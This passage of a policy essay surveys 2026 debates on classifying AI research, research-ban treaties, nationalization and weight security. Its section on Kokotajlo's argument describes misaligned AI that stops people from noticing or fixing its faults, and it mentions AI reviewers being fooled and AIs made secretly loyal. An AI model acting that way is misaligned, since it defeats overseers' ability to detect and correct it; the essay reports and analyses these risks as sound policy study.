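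His figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and closed companies' unpublished discoveries. The larger tests may matter most. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) writes that practitioners report many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones. But researchers under a cap would presumably waste less computing power. A cap would probably slow research somewhat, but nobody has good evidence of how much.

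*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), also from MIRI, discusses the alternative of stopping AI chip production before the world has enough chips to build dangerous AI. Restrictions on research would then help but might not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades. Scher and colleagues propose a research ban partly because they chose to let chip production continue, so that people could keep the benefits of AI.

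### What the draft agreement would forbid

Article VIII of the draft restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its abilities or dramatically reduce the computing it needs
- methods of training a model across scattered computers outside monitored facilities, or of getting around the cap
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
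- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Some of this research would be prohibited, and some would be "controlled", meaning it could continue under monitoring. The draft doesn't settle which topics belong in which class. Member countries would have to stop anyone from doing prohibited research, and could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it.

Research on particular applications would stay unrestricted, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. The boundary could be hard to draw in practice, because a technique that speeds up the training of a drug-discovery model might work just as well for a chatbot.

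A division of a new international technical body, with a representative from each member country, would draw these lines. In an emergency, the body's director could move them immediately for 30 days. Keeping the change after that would require approval from an executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. American officials would therefore need China's consent to change which subjects American researchers may study.

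The draft also covers accidental discoveries. A researcher who discovered a forbidden method would report it through a secure channel, and their government would share the report with the technical body, which must pass everything it receives to both the US and Chinese governments. Aschenbrenner would also keep such a method secret, but mainly to prevent China from getting it.

Scher and colleagues' main precedent for the power to restrict information is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its born-secret rule, though they note that its constitutionality is unresolved. They compare the new division to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency that they say makes everyday decisions about what counts as a nuclear secret. They also cite the Alsos Mission, which captured German nuclear scientists at the end of the Second World War, partly to keep the Soviet Union from getting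 them, and the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. The center might be a model for helping AI researchers who lose their jobs because of a ban.

They admit that such precedents show only that governments can adopt these measures, not that the measures would succeed. One weakness of the comparison with nuclear weapons is that a bomb requires uranium or plutonium, which are hard to get, whereas AI researchers at many private companies already know the methods and can test many new ones on a few chips.

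### How inspectors would look for forbidden research

Scher lists 28 measures that could help governments check whether others were obeying a research ban, while leaving open exactly what the ban would cover. Some would uncover secret projects, and others would monitor known AI companies or the chips in declared data centres. They vary enormously in cost and intrusiveness, as this selection shows:

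| Measure | Cost or intrusion | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and asylum for whistleblowers | Easy to set up, little intrusion | A US financial regulator's scheme, which has paid over $2 billion since 2010 | Someone inside has to come forward |
| Interviews with researchers | Easy to set up; the home country could supervise | Chemical weapons inspections | Researchers can lie, and polygraphs are unreliable |
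| Signed statements from several employees that no forbidden work is under way | Cheap | US rules on company accounts | Useless against a highly competent cheat |
| Full-time auditors inside AI companies | Outsiders see daily work | Resident inspectors at US nuclear plants | Covers only known organizations |
| AI review of all code and research documents | Could hide trade secrets from human inspectors | Ordinary tools that check code for bugs | Someone might fool or sabotage the reviewing AI |
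| Review of papers before publication | Delays publication | US secrecy orders on patents | Misses work that nobody submits |
| Checks on training code in monitored data centres | Inspectors need access to all the code | None that is close | Misses secret data centres |

The most intrusive measures would make an AI company something like an intelligence agency, with monitoring software on work devices, sealed offices and no personal phones. Aschenbrenner wants much the same conditions to catch spies. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

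The number of people to watch is fairly small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. The wider group that could contribute might number in the tens of thousands. A ban would also deter most people without monitoring, because few researchers would risk prison. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative.

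Secret data centres are the biggest gap in the system. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world, and a group with such a cluster could test many ideas in secret. Inspectors could make it hard for the group to try its results in a large monitored data centre, where new methods would show up in the training code, but they could not stop it from training models on its own hidden chips.

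AI that can do AI research would make this gap much wider. A covert project now needs both chips and scarce experts, but with capable enough AI it would need only the chips. The draft treaty relied on an August 2025 judgement that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance research very much. Less than a year later, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect.

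### Banning the research or only its publication

A government could also allow the research but forbid its publication, which is roughly what classification does. The public would see new products without learning how they worked. This would slow the spread of methods, but companies that already had them could keep training more capable models under a fixed cap. Scher thinks that if the leading developers neither published nor leaked their methods, other groups would be limited to what the open-source community knew, "perhaps several months behind the frontier". Secrecy at those companies alone might therefore delay other groups by only months.

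A successful ban on the research itself would leave much less to hide than a ban on publishing it. The public would keep the old papers and the existing models, and new models would improve little. If a new model suddenly did much better in tests, inspectors would have reason to suspect that someone had broken the rules. Under a ban on publication alone, outsiders could infer little from the same jump, because they would expect companies to be making progress in secret.

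But outsiders would have few ways to check that a research ban was working. Under the draft, inspectors would report what they learned about researchers to the executive council. Even member governments might receive only a summary of new models' test results. The technical body's director could publish details if that might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction, but wouldn't have to. An independent scientist who suspected that a rival country had found a better training method might have to break the law to show that the method worked.

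The draft bans the research and its publication. Its commentary suggests governments could begin with publication and funding, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

### Safety research that uses the same methods

A research ban could stop the work that would eventually make it safe to lift the ban. People who study how to make AI safe often use the same techniques as people who make it more capable, and their work sometimes improves both safety and capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began partly as a way to make AI do what people want. It also made chatbots far more useful, and Barnett counts it as algorithmic progress. A better version of the technique might well fall under Article VIII, which does not mention safety research among the activities it leaves unrestricted.

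Scher and colleagues offer a partial answer. Their technical body could make exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, even for training runs above the cap, and researchers could still study existing models. They expect countries to put resources into safety research during the halt, which they suggest lifting only after the field has solved problems reliably for years.

The case for a halt is stronger if safety researchers can learn what they need from today's models. Some AI companies hope that more advanced AI will do much of the safety research, and a halt would prevent that. Scher and colleagues consider this plan an irresponsible gamble. They argue that an AI capable enough to solve the safety problem might already be too dangerous to control, and that a less capable one might not solve it quickly. Neither side can settle the disagreement by experiment without building the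 more advanced AI.

### Whether a ban would create secret state programmes

Governments might respond to a ban by continuing the research in secret. The people most willing to break the rules would then work for a state that could protect them from prosecution, and the public would know even less about them than it knows about AI companies today.

Barnett replies that so few people can advance the frontier that a government would struggle to recruit the best of them unnoticed. Large data centres are also hard to hide. But a project with only a few researchers and ordinary computers could escape notice, as Scher and colleagues concede, especially if it pursued a different approach to AI. Recruitment would also be a much weaker clue once AI could do the research.

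The draft allows short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, but only if every member of the executive council agrees. Since the council would begin with the United States and China, either could block an inspection on its own soil. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, countries have no right to refuse such an inspection, although Scher notes that no country has ever requested one. The draft also relies heavily on the two governments spying on each other.

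Suspicion could cause trouble even if no secret programme existed. Barnett points out that a country might keep inspectors out of a military data centre for ordinary reasons, and its rivals then couldn't tell whether it was hiding AI research there.

MIRI argues more broadly that the alternatives are worse. Barnett and Scher rate the danger of losing control of AI as low under a halt and high under a US national project. These ratings are their own judgements and depend on the halt holding. Scher and colleagues accept that it might fail. Leaders could one day have to weigh the risk that a covert project will build superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves.

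## Nationalization, with and without secrecy

A secret national project and an international halt would both let the state make decisions that a few companies now make. In 2026, American politicians, columnists and executives began to discuss state control for other reasons too, including jobs, profits and lawsuits. They usually called it nationalization, a word that "can obscure as much as it clarifies", according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* The term covers some arrangements that would hide AI research from the public and others that might open it up.

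### Forms of control and the secrecy each needs

The government already has some influence over AI companies as a customer. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* calls "chump change" compared with a submarine contract. Such a contract requires secrecy only for the military work, and the company can keep selling its models to everyone else. But it can lead to more forceful control. Early in 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over military uses of AI, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

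The government can also decide who may use a model without owning any of the company that makes it. On 12 June 2026 Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security site that draws on news agency reports, describes this as the first time the government had used export controls to withdraw a frontier model. A limited group of American partners later regained access to Mythos 5, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. OpenAI agreed to give customers access to its next model, GPT-5.6, only after the government had vetted each one. The existence of these models was public, but officials explained little about the restrictions, and ordinary users could not test Fable 5 for nearly three weeks.

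A government could go further and place its own officials inside a company. They would have to keep the company's trade secrets confidential, as bank examiners do with what they learn at a bank, but nobody would need to classify anything. However, if the officials came from intelligence agencies and wanted to share classified information about foreign spies, the employees they briefed would need clearances.

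The government can own part of a company without making its work secret. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) recounts that the Trump administration has turned federal grants into a stake of roughly 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, and that it holds a "golden share" in US Steel that gives it unusual power over the company. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger stake in AI. The largest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50 percent, in shares, to a government investment fund. The government would get votes, board seats and the power to block decisions it thought bad for citizens. Classifying the companies' best models would work against this plan, because the companies couldn't sell those models to the public and their shares would be worth less.

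The pressure for secrecy is much stronger in a merged project, such as the one Aschenbrenner expects. Governments would probably merge the companies' work to stay ahead of China, and a single project would hold nearly everything worth stealing. The project could still publish its budget and test results.

An outright seizure would not have to be secret either. In August 1918 the US government took over the country's telephone and telegraph lines as a war measure and ran them openly for a year. AI companies would be harder to take over. Officials could seize the data centres and model weights, but researchers who resigned would still know the algorithmic secrets. A government that had seized a company because its technology was dangerous might want to stop former employees from revealing them.

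### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, compares a merged project with several separate ones. It concludes, with little confidence, that merging would do more harm than good, and cautions against being very confident of the opposite.

Merging American companies into one project would end the race between them, although teams inside the project might still compete. It would also end some useful competition. Rival companies have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems, and to publish safety research so that they appear more responsible.

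The effect on a race with China is harder to predict. Pooling its chips might give the United States a longer lead, which Aschenbrenner wants partly for safety reasons. But a merged project would probably be more bureaucratic, and China might respond by merging its own companies. American leaders who had justified the project as a way to beat China could also find it politically difficult to pause when a pause mattered most.

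Forethought partly disagrees with Aschenbrenner about security. It argues that a single project would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government expertise, but would also be a more tempting target and might face attacks sooner, before its defences were ready. If the project grew larger than the separate companies combined, it could even have more people and buildings to protect. Forethought therefore thinks merging is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, Aschenbrenner's main concern, because China has the skill, and would have a stronger motive, to steal from a single project.

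Forethought worries most about the concentration of power. If the project had no Western rival, fewer people would have both the expertise to recognize wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. A small group might find it easier to make an AI secretly loyal to them. The project would also have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would fall further behind it.

A well-designed project could reduce these dangers, for instance by letting many companies sell access to its models and by disclosing what the models can do. But its leaders could later drop these rules, whereas a company can't get rid of its competitors simply by deciding to. Classifying the research would remove much of the openness from the start.

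### Secrecy without a takeover

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which the state and an AI developer gradually work more closely together. The main American company, the fictional OpenBrain, starts working directly for the Pentagon in late 2026. By January 2027 it has a model called Agent-2 that it considers too dangerous to release. The people who know what Agent-2 can do are the team that built it, OpenBrain's leaders and security staff, a few dozen government officials, and Chinese spies who have been inside the company for years.

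China steals the model the next month, and the White House adds military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team. By May the company's government contract requires security clearances. Most employees get them quickly, but OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views and people sympathetic to AI safety, the last group because they might become whistleblowers. One spy remains and keeps sending algorithmic secrets to Beijing. The British government, which has an agreement to see OpenBrain's models before deployment, learns nothing, because the company counts only release to outsiders as deployment.

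In the scenario, the public is months behind OpenBrain. The company has Agent-3 in March but releases only a smaller, weaker version, in July. People first hear of its successor, Agent-4, in October, when somebody leaks a memo to the *New York Times*. Until then, most academics, politicians and journalists underestimate how fast AI is advancing, partly because few of them have access to the newest models. The government responds to the leak by setting up a joint oversight committee with the company. In one of the scenario's two endings, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down five rivals' AGI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain.

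Secrecy in the story doesn't require a born-secret law for AI, and the government doesn't formally take over OpenBrain before the leak. The secrecy comes largely from the company's decision not to release its models and, to a lesser extent, from the clearance rule in its contract. Because it is fiction, *AI 2027* can show that secrecy might grow this way but not how likely that is. Real companies have been more open than OpenBrain in at least one respect. When Anthropic decided in 2026 that its Mythos model was too powerful for immediate public release, it told the public that the model existed.

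### Who called for nationalization in 2026, and why

Most supporters of public ownership were on the left, and they wanted the public to have more say over AI and more of the money from it. Sanders argued that companies had built AI from everyone's books, code and conversations. Dustin Guastella supported him in Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), adding that if taxpayers have to rescue the industry, they should own it afterwards. *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026), also in Jacobin, favours a public stake of more than half. But the magazine also published *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026), which describes AI as a tool for cheapening labour, whoever owns it.

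Donald Trump's administration was also interested in shares, and Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*, noted that it seemed to agree with Senator Bernie Sanders. Fortune (2026) objected that a stake in companies losing tens of billions of dollars a year would be "a bailout in a blazer". Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, said Trump's ownership plan would make "George Orwell blush" (Roytburg, 2026, *Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump's AI ownership plan*).

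In August the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) that the state step in if investors won't support the companies, so that AI models can serve "democratic values, not corporate profits".

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wanted to seize the companies whether or not they failed. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published on 30 October, Ackerman (2026) wrote that the public has "no visibility into the labs", so it cannot tell whether they are building an extinction machine or committing fraud. Some readers took this as a call for a bailout, and one told him about the large sums that France paid when it nationalized industries in the 1980s. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) replied that the owners "should get nothing,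 and consider themselves lucky to get it". He sees this as a question of sovereignty, which the people must win, and suggests using the Defense Production Act to seize the companies.

Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, has mostly made predictions and accusations about nationalization, though he is sometimes counted among its advocates. Early in the year he warned that an industry that took white-collar jobs and snubbed the military would be nationalized, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. In June he told CNBC that full nationalization would become the left's mainstream position within two years (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir's Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%*).

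In September Karp went on CNBC again and claimed that AI companies wanted a takeover to escape lawsuits. NDTV's *Nationalise Us, Please* opens by reporting that Karp thinks AI companies may need to be nationalized, but its longer quotations show him attributing the idea to the companies. "The view that I believe they have is, these businesses have to be nationalised," he said, because otherwise his own clients would all sue. He argued that a company with unlimited liability could only offer the government half the business, and that the company's value would collapse when it did. Asked whether the government should take over, he said he was unsure.

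Karp says he prefers "a partnership between the state and the software industry", in a passage from his book *The Technological Republic* quoted in Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026). Palantir does a great deal of business with the US military, so it would probably gain from such a partnership. Karp offered no direct evidence of what the companies privately want. The closest evidence on record is a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said earlier in the year that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely on the current trajectory.

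If Karp were right, the companies would have a reason to welcome secrecy as well. The government can ask a court to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets, and judges sometimes dismiss the whole case as a result. Someone harmed by a classified model might never be able to prove what went wrong.

Of the officials and commentators who spoke up in 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe came closest to favoring secrecy. Antipov reports that at an Amazon Web Services summit in Washington at the end of June, he compared the abilities of frontier models to digital nuclear weapons. He supported strict government control because foreigners might steal American work and use it against the United States. However, he was defending limits on access, and appears not to have called for classifying research or taking over the companies. His comparison still suggests secrecy, because American law restricts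 nuclear weapons information as Restricted Data.

Ackerman also calls AI a weapon of mass destruction, but he draws almost the opposite conclusion. He thinks the danger gives the public a right to control the companies, and he objects that they are embedding themselves in what he calls the "Security State". Seizing the companies and then classifying their work would complete that process, and the public would see even less than it does now. Secrecy would also weaken Sanders's plan, because voters could hardly judge whether the government had blocked the right decisions if they weren't allowed to know what the companies had proposed.

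### Thierer's case against state control

Adam Thierer rejects all of these arrangements in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. He calls outright state ownership "hard" nationalization, and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft" nationalization. In his view, both rest on the mistaken premise that AI is too important to leave to competition.

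Thierer's main argument is that companies in a market discover what works by trying different ideas, since nobody knows beforehand which will succeed. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop, and they would often choose for political reasons. He adds that state control of communications technology has historically endangered free speech as well as innovation. He would address worries about AI with broad taxes or rules that apply generally.

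Thierer's argument is a strong objection to a merged project, which might commit to a single approach. It also applies to secrecy without state ownership, because companies learn much from each other's published methods and products. It has less force against placing safety inspectors inside companies, because inspectors needn't choose anyone's research. Markets are also better at revealing what customers will pay for than whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. There is also less variety to lose than the argument suggests, because few companies work at the frontier.

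### Whether private power is better checked

Critics of the companies reply that power over AI is already concentrated in private hands. *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, an essay on Schneier's website, asks whether people should entrust the technology "solely to a small group of US tech companies", and notes that Google dropped its "don't be evil" pledge. Ackerman points to Altman, whose board fired him in 2023 for being "not consistently candid in his communications". He returned within days, which suggests the board was a weak check on him.

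The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that AI companies benefit from comparing their work to the Manhattan Project because the comparison makes any limit on their power look unpatriotic. If the government treated a private company as a national security asset, the company could receive public support while remaining under very little public control.

*Reason* answers that private dominance often doesn't last. In the 2010s, politicians treated Facebook as too central to civic life to remain merely private, but teenagers later left it. This is only partly reassuring about AI, because a company that led for just two years could do lasting damage if its models were as dangerous as some of its researchers believe.

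Private companies face some checks, since competitors can expose them, customers can leave and injured people can sue. A government answers instead to voters, legislators, courts and journalists, and this accountability is the best argument for nationalization. Classification would weaken it, because it depends on people knowing what the government is doing.

Secrecy would also weaken employees' ability to resign and explain why, which is a check on both companies and governments. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and said publicly that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". On a classified project he could still have resigned, but he might have gone to prison for describing the research that alarmed him.

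## The case against classification

Some opponents of classifying AI research think secrecy would make AI itself more dangerous, some think a secret project would provoke China, and others distrust the officials who would decide what to hide. Most opponents would still keep something secret, usually the model weights.

### Too few people to catch mistakes

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, makes the safety objection in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an April 2025 blog post from the AI Futures Project. He expects companies to hide AGI for some months even without official classification. He guessed that the public typically lagged three to nine months behind the companies. He thinks the leaders of an AGI project would try to lengthen that gap because they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and being shut down.

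His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In a secret project, only a few dozen people would have the job of finding out whether the newest AI was aligned, meaning that it had the goals its developers intended.
2. A similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously.
3. This group would consult few outside experts, because each one might leak.
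4. Some faults lead an AI to stop people from noticing or fixing them. Once AIs are more capable than people and have wide access to a company's systems, a single fault of this kind could be catastrophic, and hurried development will probably produce several.
5. The most likely result is a misaligned AI that the people in charge believe is aligned.

Classification matters most at the third step, because it would turn a reluctance to consult outsiders into a legal barrier. Kokotajlo also expects insiders to find it harder to raise the alarm once the White House is involved. A president who had already agreed to keep the project secret would probably see a whistleblower as a traitor.

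The atomic bomb is a partial counterexample. Before the first test, some physicists worried that it would ignite the atmosphere. A small group of cleared scientists calculated that it wouldn't, and they were right. Kokotajlo replies that AI developers have nothing comparable to the laws of physics to calculate with, and can't predict from a model's training what goals it will end up with. He points out that SpaceX's Starships kept blowing up even though the company can simulate its rockets using well-understood physics.

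Kokotajlo wants companies to publish their best internal test results once their models reach a set level of ability. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to the models a company uses internally. The company would also publish a "safety case", a document explaining why it believes it isn't endangering the public, and its employees could criticize it online without asking permission. He would still keep the model weights away from terrorists.

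Kokotajlo thinks these measures would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower on the problem. That figure is a guess, and it doesn't measure how many more faults people would find. An outsider who can only query a model may miss things that an insider with the weights and training data would see. The government could also give a few hundred more scientists security clearances, which would partly fix the shortage of reviewers without making anything public. But those scientists would depend on the project for their access, and Kokotajlo worries about the biases of the people in charge as much as about how few they are.

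Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make rivals race harder. He now expects them to race about as hard as they can anyway, and China to learn what is happening by spying. According to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, security experts at leading companies have told him that China has probably penetrated those companies already. His new view is more convincing about China than about other American companies, which presumably spy on each other less and might well speed up after an announcement. He admits that publicity would help some bad actors and says he is more confident in his account of the problem than in any particular solution.

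### A secret project as a provocation

The case for racing to build superintelligence assumes that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to protect their own survival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that if both assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

An AI that gave one country such an advantage would have to be able to stop a nuclear power from retaliating. China and Russia would therefore have reason to see an American project as a threat to their existence, and might attack its data centres or chip factories before it succeeded. They might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the conflict small.

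Good security doesn't solve the problem. If Chinese spies can get into the project, China can keep up and the United States gains little by racing. If they can't, China has more reason to use force. Katzke and Futerman see three possible ways out and find problems with all of them:

- China might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no rival to race.
- The United States might hide how close it was to success, but its energy use, supply chains and researchers' activity would probably give it away.
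- China might hold off because it thought it could win, but the race would then be so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

Classification could hide a project's progress much better than its existence. Gladstone's interviewees thought a superintelligence cluster would use too much power to conceal. Chinese planners might see a huge, heavily guarded data centre without knowing whether the project was a month or five years from success, and they would have to prepare for the worst case.

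The other two dangers described in the paper are losing control of the AI and losing democracy at home. A decisive advantage would probably require AI to improve extremely fast, leaving little time to work out how to control it. Whoever controlled it would have power over other Americans as well as foreigners, and would have gained that power quickly, in secret and without public input.

Supporters of a race often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In their made-up example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

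If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p to it on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better if p is more than 1/9, so the country needs to be only just over 11 percent confident that its rival will hold back.

The result depends heavily on what a country gains by racing alone. If that were worth 9 instead of 2, each country would need to be more than 50 percent confident that the other would not race. If it were worth 12, racing would be better whatever the other did, and the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma. People who expect a careful American project to keep control of its AI will give racing alone a high value. Political leaders may also value sole possession of superintelligence more than their citizens would.

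Katzke and Futerman fairly present the case for racing with an example. In it, the United States believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance China will build one, which it considers just as bad, so it will build the AI. A treaty could change that decision only if inspections reduced the chance of China building one to below 10 percent.

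Aschenbrenner would also negotiate with China, but only after the United States had a commanding lead, when it could offer China a share of the benefits in return for standing down. He doubts that an agreement between near equals would last, because either could win by cheating. However, China would have most reason to attack when the United States had a commanding lead. There is some historical support for his position, since the United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and the Soviet Union didn't go to war to stop it. But the early atomic bombs were few and didn't give the United States the total dominance that both sides of this debate expect from superintelligence.

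AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* presents a shorter version of the argument, aimed at the congressional commission's proposal. It cites the Cuban Missile Crisis as an example of what happened after other countries got the bomb. During the crisis, John F. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also think a national crash programme would provoke rivals, but they would rely more on deterrence than on trust. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI when they published *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The paper argues that a country that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would try to sabotage the rival's project. It might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks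 and, if those failed, bomb data centres. Because data centres are hard to defend, every country should expect its own attempt to build superintelligence to fail, and this might persuade all of them not to try. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Deterrence of this kind works only if countries can see roughly what their rivals are doing. If a programme is classified, a rival might attack because of a false alarm or notice the danger too late. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would still have companies guard model weights to keep them from terrorists.

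A supporter of a secret project can reply that the threat of sabotage is a reason for better security, as the Harris brothers concluded from their data centre tour. It's also unclear whether China would bomb a nuclear power's data centres, or how far an AI project would have to get before China did so. If the threat isn't believable, a secret project is less likely to start a war, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's deterrent also wouldn't stop the project.

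### Guarding models without closing research

Other writers take Chinese spying as seriously as Aschenbrenner does but would protect fewer things or protect them differently. The narrowest option is to guard only the model weights. The most detailed guide to doing so is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government. The guide lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels by the attackers each should usually stop.

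| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
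| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

To move up the levels, a company would keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer employees access to them and restrict how software could reach them. Nevo and colleagues thought no company could yet reach level 5, and that one would probably need help from the national security agencies. They agree with Aschenbrenner on that point. But a company can protect its weights without stopping its researchers from publishing, so even level 5 wouldn't require anyone to classify the methods behind the model.

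This would leave methods exposed, and Aschenbrenner considers them at least as urgent to protect. Whether they are worth classifying depends largely on how soon Chinese researchers would discover them anyway.

Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, testified about AI trade secrets to a House subcommittee in May 2025. She said the government has a critical interest in protecting leading companies' trade secrets and another in understanding and monitoring what those companies are building, and that the two "do not need to be in tension".

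Toner accepts a good deal of secrecy as long as the government stays informed. Her two aims weaken the claim that the government has to take over AI research to know what is going on, but they don't settle the argument about classification, since officials could also monitor a classified project. Independent scientists would need more than government monitoring, because officials can monitor a company without telling the public what they find.

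Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist who has written books on the harms of government secrecy, would go much further than Toner. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, an article for the national security site War on the Rocks, proposes three tiers of rules:

- Low-risk models would stay unregulated, apart from some minimal public disclosure.
- Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to disclose information and test for safety. The state would also enforce secrecy for especially sensitive things, such as weights and new algorithms.
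- High-risk models would come under "a new classification system" that made the models, and the methods for building them, state secrets. Staff would need clearances, and the government would audit the data centres.

Arnold opposes classifying AI research in general but supports classifying the most dangerous part of it. He thinks a full Manhattan Project may not be necessary. His main criticism of the alternatives is that transparency rules, such as those proposed by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, can't stop a spy. That's true, but a company can both publish its safety results and guard its model weights, and Arnold's own middle tier would require it to do both.

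The tiers could be hard to apply to research. Arnold would set the thresholds partly by whether a model can make decisions on its own, plan strategically and hold on to its goals under pressure. Developers often learn whether a model can do these things only after training it, when many uncleared employees already know the training method. The same method might also produce a harmless model on a small computer and a dangerous one on a large computer. Classifying the method because of the dangerous model would also restrict people working on the harmless one.

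### What the nuclear comparison leaves out

Arnold compares the leading AI companies to private nuclear facilities, and nearly every proposal for secrecy relies on some comparison with nuclear weapons. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), Rebecca Gibbons, a political scientist who studies nuclear arms control, argues that such comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. She observes that people have compared AI to more than fifty things, from electricity to contact with extraterrestrials, but that the nuclear comparison has prevailed. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

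Gibbons finds the comparison useful in one respect. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can similarly decide alone to release a powerful model. Most Americans are uncomfortable with the president having this authority, and some members of Congress have tried to limit it. But a nuclear weapon kills people when a leader orders its use, while a released model does harm when other people, perhaps many of them, misuse it.

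The government could keep bomb designs secret for decades partly because it never had to sell the bombs. But AI companies make money by letting millions of people use their models, and a competitor can learn from a model's answers or even train another model on them. To protect the methods completely, a government might have to withhold the models too, and the public would lose their benefits in medicine, programming and many other fields.

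The comparison works better for a model that its developer considers too dangerous to release. Even then, a secret project would make the problem of sole authority worse. Americans can argue about the president's power to launch nuclear weapons because they know he has it, but they might not know who made decisions about a classified AI.

### Classification as a political weapon

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, fears that officials would use secrecy to decide who may work on AI at all. He bases this on a meeting that he and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, had with senior White House staff in May 2024.

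Andreessen described the meeting in a January 2025 interview with the New York Times, and Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing* reprints part of the interview. He said the officials told him and Horowitz that AI would be left to two or three large companies under government control. When the two asked how anyone could ban open-source AI, since it was only maths and code, the officials allegedly replied, "We classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War," and said they would do the same for maths or AI if they needed to.

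Horowitz recalls, in The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026), telling an official that regulating AI models meant outlawing some kinds of maths. The official replied, "Yes, we can do that," and mentioned nuclear physics in the 1940s.

Andreessen remembers officials saying what they would do if necessary, but Horowitz remembers one saying only what the government could do. Neither man describes an actual plan to classify AI or names the officials. Horowitz's account makes it more likely that somebody brought up classified physics, but he isn't an independent witness, because he and Andreessen attended the same meeting and run the same firm.

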